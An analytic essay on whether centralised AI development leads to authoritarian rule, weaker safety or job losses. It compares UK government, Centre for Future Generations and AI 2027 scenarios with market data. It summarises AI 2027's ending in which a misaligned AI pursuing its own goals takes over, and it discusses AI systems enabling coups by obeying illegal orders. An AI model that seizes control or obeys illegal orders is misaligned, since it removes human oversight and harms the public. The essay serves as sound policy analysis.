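# Does centralised AI development lead to authoritarianism, weaker safety and job displacement? The claims in scenario models and the evidence for them

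## What centralisation means and the three claims made about it

Centralisation of AI development is the degree to which a few organisations or states build and control the most capable AI systems. In a fully decentralised world, many companies, universities and governments would train models of similar strength. At the opposite extreme is a single project, in which only one organisation in a country or alliance may train the most capable models. Centralisation comes up often in scenario models, which are sets of possible futures that planners build by choosing uncertain factors and combining their possible values. Futures with a few dominant developers also tend to include authoritarian government, neglect of safety and the loss of human work to machines. However, their appearance in the same scenario does not show that centralisation causes these outcomes, and scenario writers do not always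 distinguish between the several meanings of "centralised".

### The dimensions of centralisation

The simplest measure of centralisation is the number of frontier developers, meaning organisations that train models at or near the highest capability of the day. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson use it in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought, an institute that studies the arrival of very capable AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Hadshar and Davidson call its development centralised when only one project does pre-training, the first and most computation-hungry stage of building a model. A government could centralise development by merging the existing projects or by closing all but the leader. Even a strict rule that companies must seek approval before each large training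 run would not centralise it, because several organisations would still have the technology.

Simply counting developers treats a leading developer and a minor one alike, so each developer's share of computing power and users also matters. State control is a separate matter. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes a range of ways the US government might control frontier AI, the most extreme being a single project under its direct command. But a government can be deeply involved without reducing the number of developers. Forethought points to defence contracts and public-private partnerships, under which several projects would continue.

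Having fewer developers can even give more countries a say in AI development. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes an international project with a monopoly, in law or in practice, on developing AGI. There would be one developer, but more governments would have a say than if ten competing companies were all based in California.

The last aspect of centralisation is access. It covers who may use the models, at what price, and whether any developer publishes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can run and alter. Wide access does not guarantee widely shared power. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs describe a developer that makes its systems available to all and still captures almost all of the economic benefit. They also describe a government that combines AI with its existing security apparatus to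 repress its citizens, which it could do with models it did not build.

AI can be centralised at one level, such as development, and not at another, such as sales or chip supply. Suppose a state owns the only project, but the project may only pre-train models and test their safety, and must pass models close to its best to many private companies, which adapt them and compete to sell them. Forethought floats a design of this kind. Development would be fully centralised, yet a small business might notice little difference from an open market. Now suppose there are twenty independent developers who all buy their chips from one supplier. A blockade of Taiwan could then disrupt all twenty at once. The actual market leans towards this second case. Stead and Hobbs estimate that Nvidia had 83 per cent of AI chip sales in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around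 90 per cent of the world's most advanced semiconductors. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) combines firms, countries, prices and open models on one axis, so a reader cannot tell which of them produces a given result.

### The arrows

Each claim about centralisation can be drawn as an arrow. An arrow from X to Y means that a change in X, with everything else unchanged, would change Y. The arrow is positive if a rise in X would raise Y and negative if it would lower Y. In the usual claims, the arrows from centralisation to authoritarianism and labour displacement are positive, and the arrow to safety investment is negative. Authoritarianism here means rule in which those in power face no effective check from elections, courts, officials or organised citizens. Safety investment is the money, staff and computing power a developer devotes to lowering the risk from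 its systems, and the delay it accepts to do so. Labour displacement is the loss of work or wages by people whose tasks machines take over.

It is not obvious in advance whether any of the arrows represents an increase or a decrease. The table gives a plausible route to each, including for the arrows that run between outcomes or back to centralisation.

| Arrow | Route to a positive sign | Route to a negative sign |
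|---|---|---|
| Centralisation → authoritarianism | Fewer outsiders can expose abuse, and the project grows together with the government | A jointly governed project denies any one country's leaders sole control |
| Centralisation → safety investment | No domestic rival gains from a delay | No rival scrutinises the systems or competes to look responsible |
| Centralisation → labour displacement | Pooled computing power brings capable systems sooner | A sole supplier sells less AI, later and at a higher price |
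| Labour displacement → authoritarianism | Rulers need workers, soldiers and officials less | People who lose their work organise against the government |
| Authoritarianism → centralisation | Rulers bring a powerful technology under their own command | Rulers divide it among agencies so that none can threaten them |
| Safety requirements → centralisation | Fixed compliance costs drive out small firms | Rules oblige the leader to share its models with followers |

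The claim about job displacement gets the least attention of the three and is the most uncertain, because centralisation could increase displacement or reduce it. Merging all Western computing power might speed up AI development, but Forethought lists bureaucracy and lost innovation as factors that could slow it down. A monopolist also lacks the strong incentive that competing companies have to sell better products sooner, to more people and for less money. Employers who cannot get or afford the best systems will replace fewer people with them.

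Stead and Hobbs use the term "human redundancy" for the way job displacement could lead to authoritarianism. People have kept a stake in their societies partly because rulers needed their labour, spending, military service and cooperation in government. If machines take over these roles, rulers have less reason to bargain with them. This could happen as easily with ten competing developers as with one. A scenario in which automation leads to dictatorship therefore supports the claim about centralisation only if centralisation caused or increased the automation.

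Reverse causation matters because it would produce the same correlations as the original claims. If authoritarian countries had the most centralised AI industries, that could be because centralisation breeds authoritarianism or because authoritarian governments nationalise industries they consider important. Safety requirements could likewise cause concentration, because a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small developer's revenue. A cost of $100 million a year is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 20 per cent for one that earns $500 million. If small developers left as a result and the remaining companies reported large safety budgets, concentration would appear to have made the industry more careful, even though the compliance cost had caused the concentration.

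### The confounders

A confounder is a third factor that affects both the supposed cause and the supposed effect, making them look linked. AI capability is the most important one here. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) lists monopoly and labour displacement as possible effects of the technology itself. AI favours big companies if each added unit of input yields more than the last (increasing returns to scale), and it displaces labour if it makes machines a more attractive purchase than workers. On this account, market concentration and job losses would occur together even if neither affected the other.

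An arms race between states may similarly explain why a scenario has both a single national project and poor safety. Fear of a competitor can push a country towards a single project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. The same fear makes countries less cautious. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who expected the United States to accept fully autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage in speed.

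Centralisation also changes rivalry and capability, which complicates the analysis. Forethought expects that an American merger would probably prompt China to speed up, in which case rivalry is partly a result of centralisation as well as a cause of it. Holding rivalry fixed throughout would then remove a real effect along with the false one. The sensible approach is to hold rivalry and capability fixed at their levels from before development was centralised, and to count later changes as part of the effect.

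### What would count as evidence

An argument for a causal link starts with a mechanism, an account of who would act differently and why. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give an example from outside frontier AI. When an Uber self-driving car was involved in a fatal crash in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an over-sensitive system would make their vehicle look worse than competitors' vehicles. So market pressure can make engineers drop a precaution. But some of the pressure came from inside the company, where the engineers wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Engineers at a monopolist could face that kind of pressure too.

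The mechanism shows that an effect is possible. To establish that it occurs and measure its size, a researcher also needs cases with different degrees of centralisation. These are scarce, since no country has yet run a single AGI project in the sense of Hadshar and Davidson. Researchers can compare other countries, earlier periods or older technologies instead, but these also differ in other ways. China and the United States, for example, differ in political system and access to advanced chips as well as in how they organise AI development.

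A useful comparison therefore has to hold the confounders fixed. Researchers can do this in mathematical models and laboratory games by changing the number of developers while keeping capability the same, but the results may not carry over to real companies and ministries. The findings also depend on what centralisation is compared with. A single project may look safe compared with an unregulated race, but not especially safe compared with several well-regulated developers. Forethought judges that the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement is much larger than the difference between the two arrangements. If that is right, a study of averages could find almost no effect of centralisation even where the design of the institutions mattered a great deal.

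### How concentrated development is now

The most capable AI models now hold their lead only briefly. The best single measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI builds by combining many test results into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after March 2023, and the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to the July 2026 issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

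These figures overstate the turnover among companies because they count models, and one OpenAI model can displace another. The differences in score are also small. Epoch AI's scores to May 2026 put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark at 155.1. The error range is 155.8 to 167.5 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 151.5 to 163.7 for Muse Spark, so some changes of leader may be noise. The index does show that several companies have close scores at the top. These four companies are all American, while Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6.

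Epoch AI found that open-weight models as a group lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, between January and May 2026. That is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag had widened slightly since October 2025, according to the June issue of *The Epoch Brief*. Anyone with enough hardware can therefore run a model close in capability to the best closed models of about four months earlier, which limits how far a leading developer can restrict access.

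Ownership of computing power is far more concentrated, and is becoming more so. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The estimate does not cover every owner. Stead and Hobbs attribute more than two-thirds to Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch's data, in which Meta has about a tenth of the world total, leaving about 61 per cent for the other four. Shares of users are harder to establish. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, but people use several such products, and a market share cannot be worked out from one product's user count.

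Capital spending suggests that hardware ownership will stay concentrated, because few newcomers could match what the largest companies spend. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the combined spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 per cent on a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the full year: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) gives slightly different totals, $207 billion for the quarter and close to $750 billion for the year, and adds that even these companies can no longer pay for it all out of earnings. Alphabet, Google's parent, plans to raise $85 billion by issuing shares.

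### Why the lead moves when the hardware does not

The companies that train the best models often don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing power from the big cloud companies, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an analysis that its author marks as tentative, estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. The five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

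Owners also divide their hardware among many uses. Google had about a quarter of the world's stock, but roughly half of its machine-learning capacity went to its cloud business, and search, advertising and recommendation systems used part of the rest. Google DeepMind, which builds the company's frontier models, may have had no more computing capacity than OpenAI. Some owners also rent hardware to their competitors. Google rents chips to Anthropic, and in 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic the whole of its Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 top-end chips, as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year. Several developers are at similar strength and new models come out every few weeks, so the newest model will often be the best one for a while.

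Economies of scale need not end competition. Forethought proposes a simple test. If the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, a second project can enter, take half the revenue and still cover its costs. If training costs 100 and total revenue is 250, two projects earn 125 each and both survive. If revenue is only 150, they would earn 75 each, so only one project can survive. The test somewhat overstates the room for competition, since two sellers would probably cut prices and reduce total revenue.

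Renting computing power also makes developers vulnerable. The owners could keep more of the hardware for their own models, or a government could pressure a few owners instead of every developer. Computing power may also become more concentrated among the developers that use it. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20 per cent of the world's computing power and quadruple their supply each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five.

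## What the published scenario models assume

Even if a few developers came to control most of the world's computing power, scenario writers would still have to decide what followed. The more careful ones publish which factors they chose, which combinations they ruled out and which links they assumed.

### How the UK government built its scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) produced its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) in four stages, using expert workshops and general morphological analysis. This method is for problems with many factors that have no common unit of measurement. The analyst lists the values each factor can take, checks every pair of values for consistency and keeps the combinations with no inconsistent pairs. GO-Science combined the method with workshops in 2023, when it needed scenarios for that November's AI Safety Summit.

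The office first picked five critical uncertainties, factors that are both highly important and highly uncertain: AI capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; the level and distribution of use; and the geopolitical context. It then drew an axis for each one between two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. Taking one extreme from each axis gives 32 (2⁵) possible futures.

In the third stage, analysts tested each outcome against every other and threw out the combinations that did not make sense. Five factors form ten pairs, and each pair has four combinations of extremes, which makes 40 judgements. A single judgement can rule out eight of the 32 futures. For example, if the analysts decide that very capable AI cannot go with very low use, they remove every future that combines the two, whatever it assumes about safety or access. Thirteen futures survived, and experts voted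 for the five they found most diverse and informative. The office then wrote these five up as narratives.

Assumptions about centralisation can enter at the consistency check or at the vote. If analysts judge during the consistency check that open models cannot be safe, only closed models will appear in the safe futures, and the finished set will seem to show that closed development is safer. In the vote, the experts wanted scenarios that contrasted, so the five they chose are not a representative sample of the 13, and it means little that a combination appears in two of them.

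In 2023 the British government's GO-Science rated each of its scenarios from 1 to 5 on every axis. The two scenarios with the widest access to AI scored 1 and 2 for safety, while the three with the narrowest access scored 4, 4 and 5. The correlation between access and safety is −0.94, where −1 would mean that safety falls in a straight line as access rises. Capability does not explain the pattern, because two scenarios had the maximum capability score of 5, yet the one with open-source models scored 1 for safety and the one with tightly held models scored 4. The 2023 scenarios therefore assume, in effect, that centralised AI is safer.

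### What changed in 2026

The June 2026 set has six critical uncertainties, because the office separated AI adoption from labour displacement after peer reviewers objected to treating them as one question. The office also renamed the "safety" axis "security" and the "ownership, access and constraints" axis "distribution and model access". It rewrote four of the old scenarios instead of starting again from 32 combinations, and replaced the fifth, Unpredictable Advanced AI, with a more hopeful one called Augmented Growth.

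The table gives the scores for the four axes that matter most here. A high Distribution score means that development is less centralised.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

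The scores are relative to what the office considers plausible by 2030. A Capability score of 1 still means AI substantially more capable than today's, and a Security score of 5 still allows for some malicious use.

At first sight the table supports the claim that centralisation displaces workers. Distribution and Displacement have a correlation of about −0.43, so the more centralised futures tend to have more job losses. But capability is a confounder. It has a correlation of −0.64 with Distribution and +0.76 with Displacement, which means that the futures with the most capable AI are also more centralised and have more displacement. A partial correlation removes the part of the relationship that capability accounts for. Writing D for Distribution, L for Displacement and C for Capability:

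r(D,L given C) = [r(D,L) − r(C,D) × r(C,L)] / √[(1 − r(C,D)²) × (1 − r(C,L)²)]

= [−0.426 − (−0.645 × 0.756)] / √[0.584 × 0.429] ≈ +0.12

The apparent effect of centralisation on job displacement disappears among scenarios with equal capability, and its direction changes from one pair to the other. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for Capability, and the less centralised of the two has two points more displacement. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both score 3, but there the more centralised one has two points more displacement, so the two differences cancel out.

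The Government Office for Science did not publish these correlations. They come from simple arithmetic on five scenarios that its staff wrote, so they show what the staff assumed and cannot establish facts about the world. They are also sensitive to small changes in the scores. The 2026 document gives Slow Burn an access score of 3 in the narrative's heading but 2 in an annex. With a score of 2, the first correlation shrinks by half, to −0.21.

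The link between centralisation and safety is much weaker in the 2026 set than in the 2023 one, with a correlation between Distribution and Security of only −0.18. Almost all of the change comes from Take-Off, since the correlation among the other four scenarios is −0.65. Take-Off is based on the 2023 scenario with tightly held models, which had a safety score of 4. The office lowered that score to 1 and added themes from Unpredictable Advanced AI, the old scenario about open-source models. The worst safety failure in the set therefore moved from a future of open models to one in which a US public-private partnership controls the best systems. No experiment or event forced the change. The two sets, produced two and a half years apart, give quite different impressions of whether centralisation is safe because the office decided to tell a different story about very capable AI.

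Security correlates much more strongly with Global cooperation, the sixth axis (+0.69). Augmented Growth scores highest on both, and Take-Off scores lowest. This fits the Take-Off narrative, in which developers dismiss warnings about their system because of an arms race with China.

### The links the office states openly

The Government Office for Science also publishes a table for each uncertainty showing how it expects that factor to relate to the others. These tables are more direct evidence of its assumptions than correlations are. No entry links Distribution with Displacement in either direction. The office links job losses to capability, adoption and security instead.

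The office links more secure AI to greater job displacement. Employers give a system they trust more access and autonomy and assign fewer people to supervise it, so it replaces more workers. Combined with the office's other links, this implies that centralisation has two opposing, indirect effects on displacement. It increases displacement by favouring closed models, which have more safeguards and are therefore more secure and easier to use in place of staff. It reduces displacement by limiting open models, which are cheap and easy to adapt and therefore more widely adopted. The office does not estimate which effect is larger.

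It treats centralisation mainly as a result of capability. Very capable AI would probably need vast amounts of data and computing power, which only the leading companies can afford. If progress is slow, open-weight developers have time to catch up. The office adds that greater capability does not guarantee centralisation, because open models have closed some of the gap even during rapid progress.

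The narratives also assume that AI can be cheap even when few companies control it, which weakens any effect of centralisation on jobs. In Transformation Economy, two US companies hold nearly the whole market, and open-weight models lag about 18 months behind. Better algorithms and more energy and computing power have still made AI cheap for most purposes, and much cheaper than hiring a person, whereas a textbook duopoly would raise prices and sell less. Displacement is high because employers adopt AI quickly and use it to replace staff. The duopoly's main effect is to send profits overseas, which reduces growth and tax revenue in Britain. The office acknowledges in its discussion of limitations that tightly restricted access could keep adoption low and so reduce displacement, even when AI is very capable, but none of the five narratives explores this case.

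A link between centralisation and safety investment is harder to find because the Security axis measures results. A future scores well if AI systems do what their operators intend and malicious use stays limited, regardless of how much developers spent on safety. In both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, investment cuts constrain safety research, but Slow Burn scores 4 for Security and Open Frontier scores 2. The office attributes the gap to how well defences keep up with attacks and how easily users can remove the safeguards from open models. The cuts follow a fall in the value of AI companies. In Open Frontier, cheap open models cause this fall by taking business from the leading companies, so decentralisation leads to lower safety investment, the reverse of the usual claim.

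The Distribution score reflects public access as well as how concentrated AI development is. Transformation Economy, with two competing companies, scores 1. Take-Off scores 2, meaning less centralised, even though its leading US companies have joined a single partnership and China has nationalised its AI sector. The public in Take-Off gets affordable systems about six months behind the best. Anyone studying the effects of a single project would put the two scenarios in the opposite order.

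None of the six axes describes the political regime, so the scenarios do not model authoritarianism. Global cooperation covers relations between states, and Adoption includes public opinion and social effects. In the narratives, hostile states send AI agents to persuade voters in Slow Burn, populist parties campaign against AI in two of the scenarios, and the US partnership holds "extreme power" in Take-Off. But the office does not describe what that partnership does to elections, courts or opponents at home. The scenarios are therefore not evidence for or against the claim that centralised AI leads to authoritarian government.

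### Scenarios that put concentration on an axis

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, used the same method with more factors. Its researchers listed 25 candidates and kept the nine that were closest to being causally independent of one another. They turned each into a yes-or-no question, which gave 512 combinations, and discarded those they thought inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. They grouped the rest into about ten storylines, which they revised using comments from 20 outside experts. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the resulting five scenarios year by year, with alternative endings.

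Two of the nine questions separate ideas that the British axis combines. One is whether there is a clear front-runner, defined as a developer at least a year ahead of all competitors. No developer has that lead today. The other is whether anyone has published the parameters of a model trained with more than 10^27 computing operations. A separate question covers rivalry between the United States and China, which is useful because the researchers can then describe a leading developer without an arms race, or an arms race without a clear leader.

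The Centre for Future Generations expects a large lead to improve safety. It could give the front-runner more time to work on scalable alignment, meaning methods that keep an AI system to its developer's goals even when people can no longer judge its work. A lead would also make it easier for governments to intervene, presumably because they would have only one organisation to deal with. An arms race could instead push developers to cut corners. These expectations are based on reasoning, and the centre cites no case of a front-runner that used its lead for safety, when it could equally have used it to develop new products.

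Several patterns in the finished scenarios result from the researchers' choices about which futures to discard. To keep the number of scenarios manageable, they left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse. They did not consider these futures unlikely, but thought misuse was more useful for policymakers to think about. Powerful open models therefore always lead to large-scale misuse in these scenarios because of an editorial choice. The researchers also ruled out an arms race in which AI has not begun to automate its own development, reasoning that governments would not then treat AI as a security priority. The scenarios therefore cannot show how a race would affect safety at a lower level of capability.

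Job loss was not among the final nine questions. The centre defined it as a rise in US unemployment of at least five percentage points because of AI, and classed it as a downstream effect that depends largely on how autonomously AI systems can work. Centralisation plays no part in that judgement. None of the nine questions, or the 16 that the researchers dropped, is about political regimes. The closest is about a public backlash in which more than 70 per cent of American, European and Chinese citizens want to stop AI progress.

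To present the five scenarios, Özcan and colleagues place them on a chart with two axes, the speed of AI progress and how concentrated its development is. They describe the axes as loosely defined and the positions as approximate. The endings show that concentration does little to determine how a scenario turns out, although the chart could lead readers to attribute the outcomes to speed and concentration.

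In the scenario The Plateau, progress slows and small, cheap, often open models spread widely. In the benign ending, a leading company's enormous training run in 2027 disappoints, investors lose interest, and people have time to adapt to AI that is useful but unspectacular. In the other ending, the same run succeeds. A second company matches the result four months later with an open-weight model, and outsiders break its protections against dangerous modifications. Automated hacking overwhelms small companies and local governments. Both endings start from the same degree of concentration and differ in whether one training run makes AI more capable.

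In the second ending, decentralisation also leads to stronger state powers and then to renewed centralisation, which reverses two of the usual causal links. Governments in the United States, the European Union and China ban the open publication of large models, and the EU turns its cybersecurity agency into a supranational police force with emergency powers. Small businesses have to buy protection from the suppliers of closed models. Openness could contribute to authoritarianism in this way, although the ending itself is not authoritarian, since elections continue.

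In the Big AI scenario, a few American companies dominate because training costs billions and they already control chips, cloud services, data and routes to customers. In one ending, tireless digital workers bring growth but leave human workers behind. In the other, called Silicon Blackmail, a handful of firms control AI so completely that even governments cannot challenge them. This power is unaccountable, but companies hold it, which makes the scenario different from one in which a government uses AI to suppress its citizens.

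The Centre for Future Generations assumes that AI research is less automated in Silicon Blackmail than in the ending with the digital workers, because the few remaining companies concentrate on commercial products and neglect basic advances. Growth in training also falls below trend. If job losses depend mainly on how autonomous AI becomes, as the centre believes, a concentrated industry of this kind could slow them.

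### Structural risk and AI 2027

Scenario builders can also ask experts to assess the factors before combining them. For *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence and the Question of Control* (2023), Kyle Kilian, Christopher Ventura and Mark Bailey surveyed specialists from the public and private sectors about the likelihood and impact of possible features of an AI future. The respondents were more confident that there would be many AI agents than that there would be a single powerful one, and they were concerned about alignment failures and AI systems that seek influence. Such ratings are useful for choosing which futures to develop into scenarios. They do not show whether one factor causes another, because an expert can rate both concentration and job loss as likely without believing that one leads to the other.

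*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) divides structural risks into three classes by cause. The first covers risks from social structures that existed before the technology, such as competition that rewards haste. The second covers risks from AI systems themselves, which change the balance of power or the way people make decisions. The third covers harmful feedback loops between the two. Centralisation fits into each class. It can be an existing feature of the market that shapes how companies build AI, a result of AI's economics, or part of a loop in which a leader uses its systems to extend its lead. The classification shows why a single causal link from centralisation to harm may be too simple, but it does not estimate how strong the causal links are.

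*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, tells one detailed story with two endings instead of combining factors. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads a Chinese rival by a few months and finds signs that its most advanced system is pursuing goals of its own. In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on for fear of losing its lead, and the AI eventually takes over and kills humanity. In the slowdown ending, the company pauses to build a safer system, while the president uses emergency economic powers to give OpenBrain the computing resources of the other leading American companies.

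The American projects merge in the ending where humanity survives. The extra computing power lets OpenBrain slow down and still stay ahead of China. Centralisation therefore improves safety in the scenario, but only if a foreign rival is close behind and leaders choose to use their lead to be cautious. It is not enough by itself, because China has also merged its leading companies and its system still turns out to be misaligned.

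The slowdown ending of AI 2027 goes well, but it leaves a small committee of officials and company leaders in control of an obedient superintelligence. AI 2027 recognises this danger and so also links centralisation to unaccountable power. Job losses play a smaller part in the scenario and result from AI's growing ability to do people's work, whoever owns it.

As is normal in a small field, the three sets of scenarios have overlapping advisers, and their writers know one another's work. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be. The Centre for Future Generations consulted Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both worked on *AI 2027*, among others. It drew early ideas from a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 and used *AI 2027* to set upper limits on its projections of computing power. It also cited the British government's use of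 morphological analysis to support its own choice of method. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience advised both the centre and the British office.

### What scenarios leave out, and what they are for

Critics often complain that people in AI scenarios do too little. The philosopher Jedlička makes this complaint about two accounts of gradual disaster in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). In Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account, moderate harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulate until society collapses. In Jan Kulveit and colleagues' account, people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through something like the human redundancy that Stead and Hobbs describe.

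Jedlička mainly objects that these accounts contain only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and resist, as writers' unions have already done over AI in film and television. Professionals who lose their jobs may be better able to organise than earlier groups of displaced workers. The same degree of centralisation could also lead to different outcomes in different countries because their institutions differ. The European Union's tradition of social protection might cushion job losses, while China's Communist Party could slow deployment or control public debate about it. People may also act before superhuman AI arrives, and Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of it has political consequences large enough to redirect its development.

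Resistance would not necessarily protect democracy. Kulveit and colleagues expect a security apparatus equipped with AI to contain any revolution, and Jedlička accepts that a suppressed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades. The disagreement is over whether organised citizens could still put pressure on a government that no longer needs their labour or obedience. Past revolts against machinery cannot settle this, because the governments that suppressed them still depended on human soldiers.

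The critique applies only partly to the scenarios discussed above, which were not its target. In Slow Burn, public opposition deters some organisations from using AI. In Transformation Economy, large protests take place and AI is the decisive political issue, yet adoption gets the maximum score. This is partly because the Government Office for Science deliberately leaves out any response by the UK government, so that officials can test their own policies against each future. Jedlička is less critical of *AI 2027*, which he thinks may be closer to reality because it includes conflict within and between states. He offers no procedure for building his mechanisms into scenarios, but simulation games partly include them by letting players react to one another.

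Defenders of scenarios would say they were never meant as predictions. The Government Office for Science presents its scenarios as tools for situations so uncertain that even the range of outcomes is unknown and more data will not produce reliable probabilities. They are meant to expose blind spots and show where a plan would fail. The Department of Health and Social Care used them this way when it assumed high AI capability, kept the three scenarios that share that assumption, and asked how the health and care system would cope in each. The Centre for Future Generations also declined to attach likelihoods to its scenarios because it wanted policymakers to think about the decisions that lead to each future. Some forecasters do estimate the likelihood of power becoming concentrated, but that is a separate exercise from building scenarios.

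This is a reasonable defence of scenarios as planning tools. A hospital manager can use one to test whether a plan would survive a world with two AI suppliers, as long as the manager accepts that such a world is possible. But a scenario can't show what merging the suppliers or breaking them up would cause, because the people who wrote it assumed those effects.

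## Arguments that concentrated AI makes authoritarian rule easier

Scenario writers give little detail on how centralised AI would lead to authoritarian government. Other authors explain the reasoning more fully, and most start from the fact that dictators depend on other people. A ruler needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. If AI systems could do their jobs, a ruler would need the cooperation of fewer people.

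### People who can refuse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways security forces restrain the government they serve. A government cannot do too much harm to the part of the population it recruits from, because the army might then overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Soldiers and police officers can also disobey particular orders. Civilian officials have a similar power. In 1973 the two most senior officials in the US Justice Department left office rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The next official in line carried it out, so a few refusals are not always enough.

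How many refusals it takes depends on how much obedience the ruler needs. Suppose a government can keep power illegally only if a share T of its enforcement capacity obeys. AI systems supply a share a of that capacity and always obey, while people supply the rest, 1 − a. The share of those people who must obey is then:

(T − a) / (1 − a)

The formula is an illustration with invented numbers, and none of the authors discussed here uses it. If T is 60 per cent and the government has no AI, 60 per cent of its soldiers and police must obey. If AI supplies half the capacity, only 20 per cent of them must, because (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. The requirement reaches zero when AI supplies 60 per cent of the capacity, even though people still supply the other 40 per cent. It also falls faster as automation increases. The first 25 points of automation lower it from 60 to 47 per cent and the next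 25 lower it to 20, so early automation could look harmless.

Real governments have no fixed T, because plotters can succeed with a tiny force if everyone else stands aside. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), gives the example of Dahomey (now Benin), where 60 troops deposed the president in 1967. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too, so a plotter cannot count on them to stand aside. Automated units would not offer this protection unless their developers had trained them to refuse illegal orders.

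AI armies would not necessarily make coups easier. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine point out that fewer people would have to go along with a coup, but that commanders could also write permissions into software, which binds more tightly than custom. They don't know which effect would be larger. Such software might well stop a rebellious colonel, but it would do less to stop a president whose orders it treats as valid. Their doubt therefore applies more to coups against a government than to abuse of power by one.

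### What centralisation adds to automation

The formula does not include the number of AI developers. If ten companies all sold obedient systems to the same government, its leader would gain as much as if one company had supplied them all. Centralisation makes a difference only if it changes the share of the AI, q, that would obey an illegal order. The share of people who must obey then becomes (T − qa) / (1 − a).

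Suppose AI supplies 60 per cent of enforcement capacity, split equally between two companies. One company's systems obey the ruler and the other's refuse, so q is one half. The ruler then needs (0.6 − 0.3) / 0.4, or 75 per cent, of the remaining soldiers and police, compared with 60 per cent if there were no AI. In this example automation helps the ruler only if q is greater than T. With a single supplier, q would probably be close to 0 or 1, because its systems would share the same training. They might all obey, or they might all refuse, in which case the ruler would fail even if every soldier and police officer obeyed.

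Davidson and colleagues are worried about the second possibility. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They cite Epoch AI's estimate that the largest AI company will have computing power of around 10^23 operations per second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17, so a company whose AI was as efficient as the brain could run between one million and ten billion copies. This range is too wide to be very useful as a forecast, but even one million is almost eight times the 130,000 people who worked on the Manhattan Project at its peak. The Manhattan Project figure comes from Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

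The simplest danger is that leaders openly demand AI systems that obey them personally. In an example from Davidson and colleagues, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which takes priority. The leader has a reasonable argument for this, because he is commander-in-chief. In a constitutional crisis, the courts and the government may also disagree about which orders are legal, and many people would not want a machine to decide. Centralisation has only a small direct effect on this danger. A government could write the same demand into contracts with ten suppliers, although having ten makes it more likely that at least one will reject the terms and make the dispute public.

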